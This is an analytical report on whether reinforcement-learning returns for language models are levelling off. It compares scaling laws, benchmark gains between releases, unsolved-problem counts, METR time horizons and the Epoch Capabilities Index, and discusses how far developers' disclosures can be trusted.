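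Without a total for compute, nobody outside Meta can tell whether Muse Spark's RL run was large by the standards of OpenAI or Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that the model's successor, Muse Spark 1.1, still trailed the two rivals' flagship models on an open-source coding benchmark in July. Meta started late, so it may have been on a part of the scaling curve that its rivals had already passed.

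### Did OpenAI use one base model for 18 months?

AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis write in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If so, better pretraining can't explain the gains across those releases. Kourabi and Patel attribute 18 months of improvement entirely to post-training (everything after pretraining) and more RL compute.

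They give no source for the claim, and it appears to have no independent public confirmation. OpenAI doesn't settle such questions publicly. In September 2026, Stratechery asked the company's president, Greg Brockman, whether its new model, Astra, came from a new pretraining run. He declined to discuss the model's internal details but said it was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 processors (*An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*).

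There is some indirect support for the claim of a shared base model. In Lorica's comparison, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, as one would expect if they shared a base model. However, two different base models of similar quality would give the same result, and the comparison doesn't cover GPT-5. Kourabi and Patel also wrote in January that OpenAI had just fixed its problems with pretraining, which fits the much faster fall in loss that the company later reported for 2026. That makes their claim about the shared base model somewhat more credible but doesn't confirm it.

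Even if Kourabi and Patel are right, RL compute can't explain all of OpenAI's gains. They say that OpenAI feeds data from its projects back into mid-training, an extra stage of training on selected data between pretraining and RL, and that this improves performance in all areas. Millidge estimates that mid-training on synthetic reasoning examples can take a model 80% of the way to the state it reaches after RL. A shared base model would rule out better pretraining as the cause of OpenAI's gains, but it wouldn't show how much of them came from RL rather than from mid-training, better tasks or longer reasoning.

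### How much the developers' confidence is worth

Developers have information about their next models that outsiders lack. Writing for Epoch AI in 2025, Josh You judged that o3 was probably not at a ceiling, partly because OpenAI's researchers were confident and had direct knowledge of the next models. Anthropic's Science of Scaling team studies how to turn compute into better models. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* describes the team's work as reducing uncertainty before the company uses the compute. A developer with such a team could see returns falling months before the public did.

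Developers also gain from optimism. In an interview on 30 April 2026, published as *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026), Brockman described OpenAI's business as buying, renting and building compute and reselling it at a margin. He said of scaling that "There's no wall", but he was talking about neural networks in general, so the remark is weak evidence about RL regardless of his incentives. Companies also choose which curves to publish, and a flat one would rarely help them sell a model or raise money. Meta faced accusations in April 2025 that it had trained an earlier model on test questions, which an executive denied.

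Optimistic statements are poor evidence because executives would probably make them even if saturation were near. Admissions of difficulty are more informative, since Dubois had no commercial reason to dwell on the cost of sampling, nor Vinyals on the shortage of data. Both describe obstacles that make RL harder to scale, but neither says returns have already fallen.

### What the long-runway view predicts for each sign

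On this view, each tenfold increase in RL compute should keep raising benchmark scores by at least as much as before. Denain, replying to Ord, allows for larger gains as methods improve. Amodei's argument about transfer implies that scores should also rise on kinds of work that developers didn't train for, which is a stricter test. If gains held up only in mathematics and coding, that would support Ord's argument.

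The ratio of RL to pretraining compute should rise and then level off, as the short-runway view predicts. Amodei says pretraining is also still producing gains, so a developer may want to expand both. A plateau in the ratio would then reflect a balanced budget and wouldn't imply that RL had stopped working.

If Millidge is right, new base models should keep arriving, because the cycle he describes depends on them. Higher spending on pretraining would then be preparation for the next round of RL, though it could look like a retreat from RL. According to 张, Millidge and the other two researchers in Patel's discussion also expect releases to speed up, from about one every three months to weekly and eventually daily. Longer gaps between releases would be evidence against their view, unless a shortage of processors explained the delay.

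Developers will probably buy more training environments, and in new subjects, because RL needs a steady supply of tasks. If broad training produces the general skills that Amodei expects, they may eventually need fewer environments for each new kind of work. A later fall in purchases could therefore mean that RL has succeeded.

Both sides agree that training budgets will eventually limit how fast RL compute can grow, and Amodei and Ord both assume log-linear returns. They disagree about whether the next tenfold increase in compute is worth its price. That depends on how fast methods improve, how far the skills transfer, and how much customers will pay for a better model.

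## What training curves can and cannot show in advance

Ord and Amodei both extend a straight line, on which every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so any such line must eventually bend. Developers plot scores throughout a run, but whether they can predict the bend depends on the shape of the curve and how much of it they have observed.

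### The sigmoid and log-linear laws

Khatri and colleagues write their sigmoid curve as:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

- C is the RL compute used so far, in GPU-hours (one processor running for one hour).
- R(C) is the average pass rate on held-out tasks at that point.
- R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches but never passes.
- Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
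- B sets the steepness. A larger B squeezes the gain into a narrower range of compute.

The total possible gain is A − R₀, and the rest of the formula gives the share of that gain the model has achieved so far. The share is one half when C equals Cmid and close to 1 when C is many times larger than Cmid, at which point more compute adds almost nothing.

The log-linear law has no ceiling. If R₀ now stands for the score at some reference amount of compute, Cref, and b for the points gained per tenfold increase, it reads:

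R(C) = R₀ + b × log₁₀(C / Cref)

The two laws are hard to tell apart over part of their range. For example, a hypothetical run might have R₀ = 0.30, A = 0.70, B = 1 and Cmid = 10,000 GPU-hours.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Pass rate | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.34 | |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.70 | 0.03 |

An observer with only the first three scores would fit a straight line and predict about 0.83 for the fourth. The actual gain is only a fifth as large as the one before, even though the last step uses nine times as much compute as all the training before it.

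More frequent measurements would have given some warning. With extra scores at about 3,160 and 31,600 GPU-hours, the gains up to 100,000 hours are 0.06, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.06, and the last is visibly smaller than the two before it. A developer that tests its model every hundred steps has these intermediate scores. Outsiders usually get one score per release, so if each release uses ten times the RL compute of the last, they see only the scores in the table.

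### What raised the ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' experiments

Most experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers first tested design choices one at a time, in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. They combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours to see whether each still mattered. They then ran ScaleRL for 100,000 GPU-hours, as many as DeepSeek used for RL on the model it trained without imitation, though the ScaleRL run used newer processors. The whole study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours.

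Three repeat runs gave ceilings within about 0.015 of each other, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as noise. Several changes had larger effects:

| Run | Fitted ceiling (A) | Cmid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Room for answers of 32,000 tokens, up from 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| 2,048 rollouts per update, up from 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |

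Two newer formulas for the update led to much higher ceilings than a widely used older one. Other choices, such as how the update averages over tokens, how it rescales advantages, and whether it penalises long answers, mostly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling.

The effect of a choice also depended on the rest of the recipe. More precise arithmetic had raised the ceiling of an early version, but it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in the finished recipe. Every variant with one choice undone ended within the margin of error of the others. A developer therefore can't predict a new recipe's ceiling by adding up the improvements from separate experiments.

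Training recipes with higher ceilings can score lower at first. According to the fitted curves, the standard run had made 79% of its eventual gain after 5,000 GPU-hours, while the run with larger updates had made only 21%. The standard run had the higher score at that point, so choosing by score alone would have meant picking the recipe with the lower ceiling.

### How far ahead early scores can predict

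For the longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to scores from the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict scores for the next 50,000. The fit put the ceiling at 0.645, and the later scores followed the predicted curve closely. The ceiling stayed the same when they left out the scores from before 5,000 GPU-hours.

The result depended on choosing the right kind of curve. Researchers usually fit pretraining results with a power law, in which the remaining distance to the ceiling shrinks by the same proportion each time compute doubles. A power law fitted to the same scores put the ceiling at 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve everything. When fitted without the scores before 5,000 hours, it put the ceiling at 0.74. It gave the right ceiling only when fitted to late scores, such as those between 30,000 and 60,000 hours.

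This test was easier than it sounds, because the curve had already flattened considerably when the prediction began. The published values of Cmid and B imply that the model had made about 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. The shorter standard runs were similar, with about 90% of the gain complete at the end of the fitted part and 97% at the end of the run. For Llama 4 Scout the figures were 90% and 98%. The experiments therefore show that a sigmoid can predict where a curve will level off once it has started to bend, but not that it can do so from the straight part, which an early warning would require.

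*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* describes a test that began earlier in training. Its researchers trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The two laws fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well, each explaining more than 99% of the variation on average. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. The researchers could not have predicted this difference from how well the laws fitted the early steps.

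Predictions for up to twice the compute were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all benchmarks, but less so for coding and planning. A doubling is only about 0.3 orders of magnitude. RL compute doubles in about five weeks at the pace of growth between o1 and o3, and in six months if it grows fourfold a year. Even if the result carried over to frontier models, developers would get a few weeks' to a few months' notice of a slowdown.

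Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found that a third law fitted their results. They trained 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. They measured L, the share of 500 held-out problems that a model got wrong:

log L = −k × log C + E

Here E is a constant and k measures how efficiently the model learns. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the failure rate by the same proportion. If k were 0.1, the failure rate would fall by about a fifth each time, from 50% to 40%, then 32%, then 25%. The gains shrink at every step even though this law has no ceiling short of a perfect score, so shrinking gains alone do not show that a low ceiling is near.

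This law also explained more than 99% of the variation. It predicted the rest of a run from its early steps, and it predicted how efficiently the 72-billion-parameter model would learn from the results of models with up to 32 billion parameters. It fitted Llama 3 models equally well. But Tan and colleagues note that learning efficiency stayed nearly constant during the period of rapid improvement, which is also when the sigmoid looks most like a straight line.

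The reported "saturation" refers to slowing gains in learning efficiency as models get larger, rather than to a flattening training curve. Efficiency rises with model size, but more slowly beyond 32 billion parameters. The largest model still learned more efficiently than the smaller ones. This finding can help a developer choose a model size, but it offers little guidance on how much longer to train the model.

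### Problems that stay unsolved

A single average can hide which problems a model is getting better at. In *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, Noukhovitch (2026) split up a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's average score on the 30 questions of the 2025 AIME during RL training on mathematics. He labelled questions "hard" if the model had failed them in all 32 attempts before training, and divided the rest equally into "medium" and "easy". The average pass rates started at 0% for hard questions, 3.8% for medium and 22.7% for easy.

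The average rose during training, as it usually does. Most of the rise came from easy questions that the model had already solved sometimes and learned to solve most of the time. At the end of training, most of the hard questions were still unsolved after 32 attempts. Noukhovitch calls this pattern the Matthew effect, after the biblical line about the rich getting richer. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) likewise finds that RL helps models finish their answers and succeed more reliably, but rarely lets them solve problems that the base model can't.

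A model learns nothing from a problem when every rollout fails. But Chen, He and Zhao (2026) found in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* that many hard problems stay unlearned even when some rollouts are correct, and that existing training and sampling techniques don't fix this.

The count of unsolved problems could give an earlier warning than the average score. Suppose the ceiling in the invented run above is 0.70 because the model never becomes able to solve 30% of the held-out problems but eventually masters the rest. At 10,000 GPU-hours, the average is 0.50 and rising in what looks like a straight line. A developer who knew that the model was making no progress on that 30% could already tell that the average would stop at 0.70, although it would not flatten until after 100,000 GPU-hours.

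Problems that a model will never learn to solve are hard to distinguish from those it hasn't learned to solve yet. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes hard coding problems on which a model makes no visible progress for hundreds or thousands of steps and then improves abruptly. The wait may be even longer in a large mixed set of problems, because the model returns to each one so rarely. The pattern that Noukhovitch found also appeared in a run whose average was still improving, so treating its presence alone as a warning would cause many false alarms. A more informative sign would be a drop in the rate at which unsolved problems become solvable while the average is still rising.

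One useful count is the share of training problems that a model solves on some attempts but fewer than three-quarters, since these provide most of the learning signal. In *sGPO* (2026), this share fell from 53.3% to 36.0% after a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model made one pass through its training set. The share of problems it never solved fell from 37.6% to 29.6%, while the share it solved on at least three-quarters of attempts rose from 9.1% to 34.4%. Problems were leaving the middle group by becoming easy about three times as fast as unsolved problems were entering it. If that continued, the model would run short of useful problems while its average score was still rising.

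However, the model had practised on these problems and not on AIME questions, which may be one reason why more of these problems became solvable. The earlier caution about Meta's pass@16 curve for Muse Spark also applies here, because that curve covered only training tasks.

Pass@k alone can also mislead, because it shows only the net change in how many problems a model can solve. If 10 problems out of 100 become solvable and 12 others stop being solvable, pass@k falls by 2 points, which hides the 10 gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks gains and losses separately, with 256 attempts per problem. By the second pass through the training data, the model could solve some problems that the base model never solved, but by the twentieth it could no longer solve some of these.

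Whether RL raises or lowers pass@1024 also varies with the benchmark. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, RL training usually raised the pass rate but lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that the base model rarely solved, training on mathematics alone raised the pass rate from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Developers would need to track unsolved problems in several subjects before concluding that RL had stopped helping the model solve new ones.

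Whether a problem counts as unsolved depends on how many attempts the model gets and how long each attempt may run. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a 72% chance of failing 32 times in a row, but only an 8% chance of failing 256 times. *POPE* (2026) notes that cutting off long attempts makes easy problems look hard, so it allows up to 32,000 tokens per attempt when measuring difficulty. With few attempts or a tight token limit, a problem can move from unsolved to solved just because the model has become more reliable or more concise.

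### Training on the hard problems directly

Researchers have found several ways to get learning started on problems that a model always fails. *POPE* gives the model the beginning of a correct solution and lets it continue, so that some rollouts succeed. The model also learns to solve such problems without the help. In *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) used hints that the model generates itself. Noukhovitch proposes a method called Never Give Up.

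The gains from partial solutions are moderate. According to *Reinforcement Learning With Hints*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, a model trained this way scored 53.1% on the 2025 AIME, against 49.6% with ordinary RL. On HMMT, a harder contest, it scored 37.8% against 31.0%. Pass@16 improved less, by 1.2 points on AIME and 3.7 on HMMT, so much of the benefit was again greater reliability. The method also needs problems with known solutions, which are expensive to obtain in some fields and don't exist for open research questions.

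The average score can be a worse guide than usual when training focuses on hard problems. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model trained only on hard problems. Its pass@128 rose steadily on problems that the base model could not solve, but fell over the whole test set because the model gradually forgot how to solve easier ones. Someone who saw only the overall score would have concluded that training had stopped working, even though the model was learning to solve new problems.

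Ordinary RL almost routinely leaves a group of problems persistently unsolved, so finding one barely raises the probability that saturation is near. Problems that stayed unsolved after a developer had tried giving the model partial solutions and hints and training it for longer would be much stronger evidence of a limit in the model itself. Outsiders would need to know which of these methods the developer had tried, and developers rarely publish that.

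### When the recipe or the tasks cause the plateau

Some runs flatten because training becomes unstable. Khatri and colleagues' starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when the length limit was cutting off more than 10% of the model's answers. They found that cut-off rates of 10–15% usually came before a drop in performance that didn't reverse by itself, and they recommend watching the rate closely. In their finished recipe, it stayed below 5% for most of the run. A rising cut-off rate is therefore an early warning of a breakdown that a better recipe can prevent.

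Some researchers have proposed entropy, a measure of how varied a model's word choices are, as another guide to future progress. Entropy fell throughout training in all of Khatri and colleagues' experiments. Two runs with different numbers of rollouts per update had almost identical entropy at each step, but one did far better on outside benchmarks, so falling entropy didn't show which run had more room to improve.

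A plateau can also come from the choice of training problems rather than a fixed limit on what the model can learn. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes a search puzzle that a model never solved, so it had nothing to learn from. Rewarding partial progress or variety didn't help. The model eventually learned to solve the puzzle after the researchers mixed easier versions into the training set. However, *RL Grokking Recipe* warns that adding loosely related problems may not help and that many hard problems have no natural series of easier steps leading up to them.

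Khatri and colleagues also raised the performance ceiling by permanently dropping any problem once the model solved it in at least 90% of attempts. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, a model could see each problem up to 25 times with little loss in performance, but 100 repetitions led it to overfit. Repetition is therefore less likely to explain a plateau after a few passes through the data than one after a hundred.

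A curve can also keep rising on one set of tasks after progress has stopped on others. In Khatri and colleagues' runs with fewer rollouts per update, scores on outside benchmarks stalled early while scores on held-out problems from the training set continued to improve. Tan and colleagues found that training on mathematics improved scores on other mathematics tests but barely helped with code or science, and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. A developer watching only its own held-out tasks could miss the kind of slowdown Ord expects, in which RL keeps improving performance on the kinds of tasks developers train on but adds little elsewhere.

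### From small open models to the frontier

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models far smaller than those of the leading developers. The longest runs by Tan and colleagues used around 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute used for DeepSeek-R1's RL training. Tan and colleagues say they couldn't test larger models or subjects other than mathematics. Most of the work on unsolved problems used models with 4 billion to 14 billion parameters.

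Model size affects both how fast a model learns during RL and the score at which it levels off. Llama 4 Scout passed the final score of Khatri and colleagues' smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute. The small-model experiments on dividing compute between pretraining and RL also suggest that the returns from RL are linked to pretraining. An 8-billion-parameter model may therefore plateau well below what a frontier model can reach with the same tasks. But frontier developers have scaled RL much further, so they may already have reached a flat part of the curve that cheaper experiments never reach.

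Tests built for small models have the same problem. *MATH-Beyond* introduces a benchmark of problems that common open models with up to 8 billion parameters fail to solve even after many attempts. Two models with further RL training still did poorly on it with 1,024 attempts per problem. The benchmark is a good way for outsiders to check whether RL lets a model solve problems its base model can't, but it covers high-school topics, which no longer challenge the best models. Testing frontier models this way would require much harder problems and access to the models before RL, which leading developers seldom give.

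For now, developers are the most likely to see a frontier curve bend, while outsiders have to look for the effects in what developers release. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* says that groups scaling RL commonly predict the learning curve, and that academics have found this hard to copy, partly because they lack stable training set-ups. The gap between developers and outsiders may be growing. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, told an audience at Cornell in November that complete post-training at the frontier was rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it needs. He also said that the open literature still leaves many important ideas unexplored.

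## Benchmark gains between model releases

Since outsiders usually see only finished models, the best they can do is compare two releases:

gain per tenfold increase = (later score − earlier score) ÷ log₁₀(later RL compute ÷ earlier RL compute)

If RL returns were falling, the benchmark gain for a given increase in RL compute would shrink from one pair of releases to the next. Checking this requires three releases from the same developer, their scores on one benchmark, and disclosure of the two increases in RL compute between them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published all of this for any series of models.

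### The few disclosed increases

Most of the debate relies on one figure, a tenfold increase in compute from o1 to o3, which comes from a chart with an unexplained compute axis. Epoch AI thinks the axis shows RL compute, because the first version of o1 on the chart scored about 25% on AIME with one ten-thousandth of o3's compute. If the axis showed total compute, OpenAI would have had to test many versions of o1 whose pretraining had barely begun.

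| Release | Public information on RL compute |
|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | Ten times as much as o1, according to a chart |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | About equal to pretraining compute, according to a chart |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | No multiple; Ord inferred a tenfold increase from its token use |
| Muse Spark (April 2026) | A curve of scores against training steps, without the compute per step |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (October 2026) | A cost of $2.6 million and a curve of scores against spending |

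Such disclosures have been very rare in 2026. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities lists at least 18 models that OpenAI and Anthropic released between January and August, and neither company seems to have published how many times RL was scaled up for any of them. The clearest exception is the code editor company Cursor, which has said more about RL for its Composer models.

On Xiaomi's curve, MiMo-V2.6-Pro gained 14.2 points on DeepSWE over the whole run. Unless its score dipped early on, the last tenfold increase in spending, from $0.26 million to $2.6 million, added at most 14.2 points. Without a comparable figure for an earlier or later model, nobody can tell whether that return is rising or falling.

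### Why gains shrink near the top of a benchmark

On OpenAI's AIME chart, four tenfold increases in RL compute raised the score from 26% to 88%, an average of about 15.5 points per increase. A fifth increase at that pace would bring the score to 103.5%, above the maximum of 100%. The gain in points therefore has to shrink, even if the returns from RL don't diminish.

A log-odds scale allows for this. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm:

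log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Scores of 26% and 88% have log-odds of −1.05 and 1.99. That is a rise of 3.04 over four steps, or 0.76 per step, which multiplies the odds by about 2.1. The table continues at that pace. Only the 26% and 88% scores come from OpenAI's chart.

| Tenfold increases in RL compute | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | |
| 1 | 43% | 17 |
| 2 | 62% | 19 |
| 3 | 77% | 16 |
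| 4 | 88% | 11 |
| 5 | 94% | 6 |
| 6 | 97% | 3 |

The fifth increase yields the same gain in log-odds as each of the first four, and each of the last two increases cuts the share of wrong answers in half. Measured in points, the fifth gain is about 60% smaller than the average of the first four.

A constant slope in log-odds is a special case of the sigmoid law in which the ceiling is 100%. If the ceiling were lower, the log-odds slope would fall too. If the next tenfold increase raised the score only to 90%, the log-odds would rise by 0.2, about a quarter of the earlier pace, which would be a warning sign. But AIME has only 30 questions a year, so 90% and 94% differ by about one question. When a model answers each question once, chance typically moves its score by about 5 points.

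A benchmark is therefore most useful in the middle of its range. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* describes how, as inference compute grows, scores look linear between about 20% and 80% and then have to level off. At 0.76 per tenfold increase, a model would cross that range in fewer than four increases. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) notes that tests meant to last for years now saturate in months.

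There is no special reason to treat the log-odds scale as the right one. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale of AI capability on which one extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius does for heat. If so, any claim that progress is slowing depends partly on the choice of scale. A drop in gains that appears in points but not in log-odds is very weak evidence of saturation. A drop on both scales, on several benchmarks where scores still have room to rise, would be much stronger evidence.

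### What else changes between two releases

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* shows how much of one release's gain came during RL. The DeepSWE score rose 52.9 points, from 19.0 for the previous model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, to 71.9 for the finished MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The RL run added only 14.2 of those points, so crediting RL with the whole gain would overstate its contribution almost fourfold. Most of the improvement was already present when the run began, after mid-training on examples of agents at work and a short stage of imitation.

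Outsiders can't make this correction for most releases because they don't know which base model the developer used. Kourabi and Patel say that o3 came from GPT-4o, while Epoch AI considered it very possible that it came from GPT-4.1. On Epoch AI's capability index, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129.4, GPT-4.1 scores 137.5 and o3 scores 147.1. o3's gain over its base model is therefore 17.7 points if that model was GPT-4o and 9.6 points if it was GPT-4.1.

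Longer reasoning is another confound. During the RL training described in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 68% to 80%, while its average answer length grew to more than 20,000 tokens. Token use also generally rose with scores in Xiaomi's run.

Epoch AI tried to separate the effects of training and longer reasoning in the first reasoning models. It fitted a curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute for a family of models, then used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute the ordinary model would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart. For o1 on GPQA Diamond, the science benchmark, the estimate was about nine times as much. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a middle value of about 10, and training and extended thinking contributed roughly equally.

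Epoch AI credits training with half of the gain, a larger share than Ord found when he compared the same Claude models at equal length. Part of the difference may come from how Epoch AI separated the effect of training from that of longer answers. Even with extended thinking off, Sonnet 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the half credited to training also reflects longer answers.

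Better algorithms can raise a score without any further RL training. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) describes SURGE, a method that builds a new model from versions saved during a finished RL run. SURGE raised a DeepSeek model's score on the 2024 AIME from 50.8% to 54.2%, and the new model used slightly fewer tokens. That is a small gain on a small test, but accuracy also rose on the other eight benchmarks, and the average gain across all nine was about two points. Because SURGE adds no RL compute, these gains can't be expressed per unit of added compute.

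Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps when it works as an agent, and a new release may come with a better one. To check whether its gains depended on the harness, Xiaomi ran a separate experiment in which it trained a model with four harnesses and also tested it with three others. The average pass rate on those three rose from about 50% to 66%, so some of what the model learned carried over to harnesses it hadn't trained with.

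Benchmark tasks can also resemble the training tasks. Coding made up 68% of Xiaomi's RL tasks, so a higher DeepSWE score shows progress on the kind of work Xiaomi trained for, but may not indicate much progress on other kinds.

Some score gains come from models attempting more questions. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested models on factual questions. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a comparable RL-trained model left only 63. On the questions both attempted, accuracy barely changed, from 17.4% to 17.1%. If a benchmark counts correct answers and doesn't penalise wrong ones, the second model will score higher even though it is no more accurate on those shared questions. DeepSeek-R1 also skipped far fewer questions than the model it came from, DeepSeek-V3, but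 its accuracy on the questions both attempted rose too, from 27.5% to 34.6%.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To isolate the gain from RL, a tester would compare two versions of one base model that differ only in RL compute, on tasks that neither has seen. Both would get the same tools, number of attempts and token limit.

When Tu and colleagues reran widely cited models with matched settings, several reported gains shrank a lot or disappeared. For two small models, STILL-3-1.5B and Polaris-7B, the published and reproduced AIME scores differed by 7.9 and 6.1 points. Changing the settings can therefore move a score by up to half the average gain that OpenAI's chart shows for a tenfold increase in RL compute. Tu and colleagues still consider RL effective on checkable tasks, but they want developers to publish curves of accuracy against the number of attempts, with the variation between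 runs, and to check whether the model has memorised the test.

RL training often makes long reasoning more productive, so comparing models at a single tight token limit would hide part of the gain from that training. Plotting score against tokens for both versions avoids this problem because it shows whether the newer model does better at every length or only at lengths the older one could not use well.

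Outsiders can limit the tokens and write new tasks for any model they can buy access to. They can't choose the base model or get two versions with known amounts of RL unless a developer releases them. Outsiders therefore lack the most important control for the leading closed models.

### Time horizons

Researchers can avoid the fixed top score with a measure that keeps rising as tasks get harder. The best known is METR's time horizon, which rates tasks by how long they take skilled people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For each model, METR fits a curve of the chance of success against the human time, t. In log-odds, the curve is a straight line:

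log-odds of success = β × ln(h ÷ t)

Here β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero and the model is as likely to succeed as to fail.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

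METR (2026) estimated that models' time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, up from less than fourfold. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

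Any particular set of tasks can measure only up to a limit, even though the scale itself has none. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the months to February, described even the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. An old set of tasks could therefore show an apparent slowdown simply because it no longer had tasks hard enough for the models to fail.

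Equal doublings of the time horizon may also represent unequal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. As models' horizons passed through this range, progress would have seemed to speed up and then slow down even if underlying ability had grown at a constant rate.

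For judging a slowdown, the trend in METR's time horizons matters more than their level, and the trend has held up well. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human task times, including failed attempts. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The analysis did not test whether METR's more skilled people tended to take the harder tasks. If they did, their times would understate how hard those tasks are, and the doubling time could change.

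### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. As models master older benchmarks, harder ones extend the scale upwards.

Epoch AI calculated from data as of 1 September 2026 that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for earlier models. A straight line fits the scores since then well, with no obvious bend.

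The gap at the end of the series could easily be mistaken for a slowdown. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 points on 9 June, and no model in the data beat it in the following 12 weeks. By the start of September, the trend line had reached about 165. But two earlier gaps between records, after o1-mini and after o1, lasted about 14 and 15 weeks, and progress resumed both times. The data also end before the autumn's releases, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

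Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found that progress on three of four measures became roughly two to three times as fast with the arrival of reasoning models. These were the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The fourth, based on a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their RL training at such conditions. But there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

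### Why overall progress is a poor guide to RL returns

Time horizons and the ECI measure what all of a developer's work achieves together. In simplified form:

total gain = (points per tenfold increase in RL × number of tenfold increases) + gain from everything else

Suppose one release gains 10 points from a tenfold increase in RL compute and 4 from other sources, for a total of 14. In the next release, another tenfold increase adds only 5 points, but a better base model and longer reasoning add 9. The total is still 14, so progress looks steady to the public even though RL is saturating. Total progress can also slow sharply while each tenfold increase still brings the same gain, if RL compute grows more slowly.

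Epoch AI found a break in the trend, with progress speeding up around the time that developers began using more RL, more inference compute and models that reason at length. The timing suggests that the combination worked, but it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

The recent speedup in Anthropic's benchmark gains is just as hard to attribute. Scores on the company's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speedup to AI doing research, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. If so, the faster pace comes mostly from more research effort, not from better returns on RL compute.

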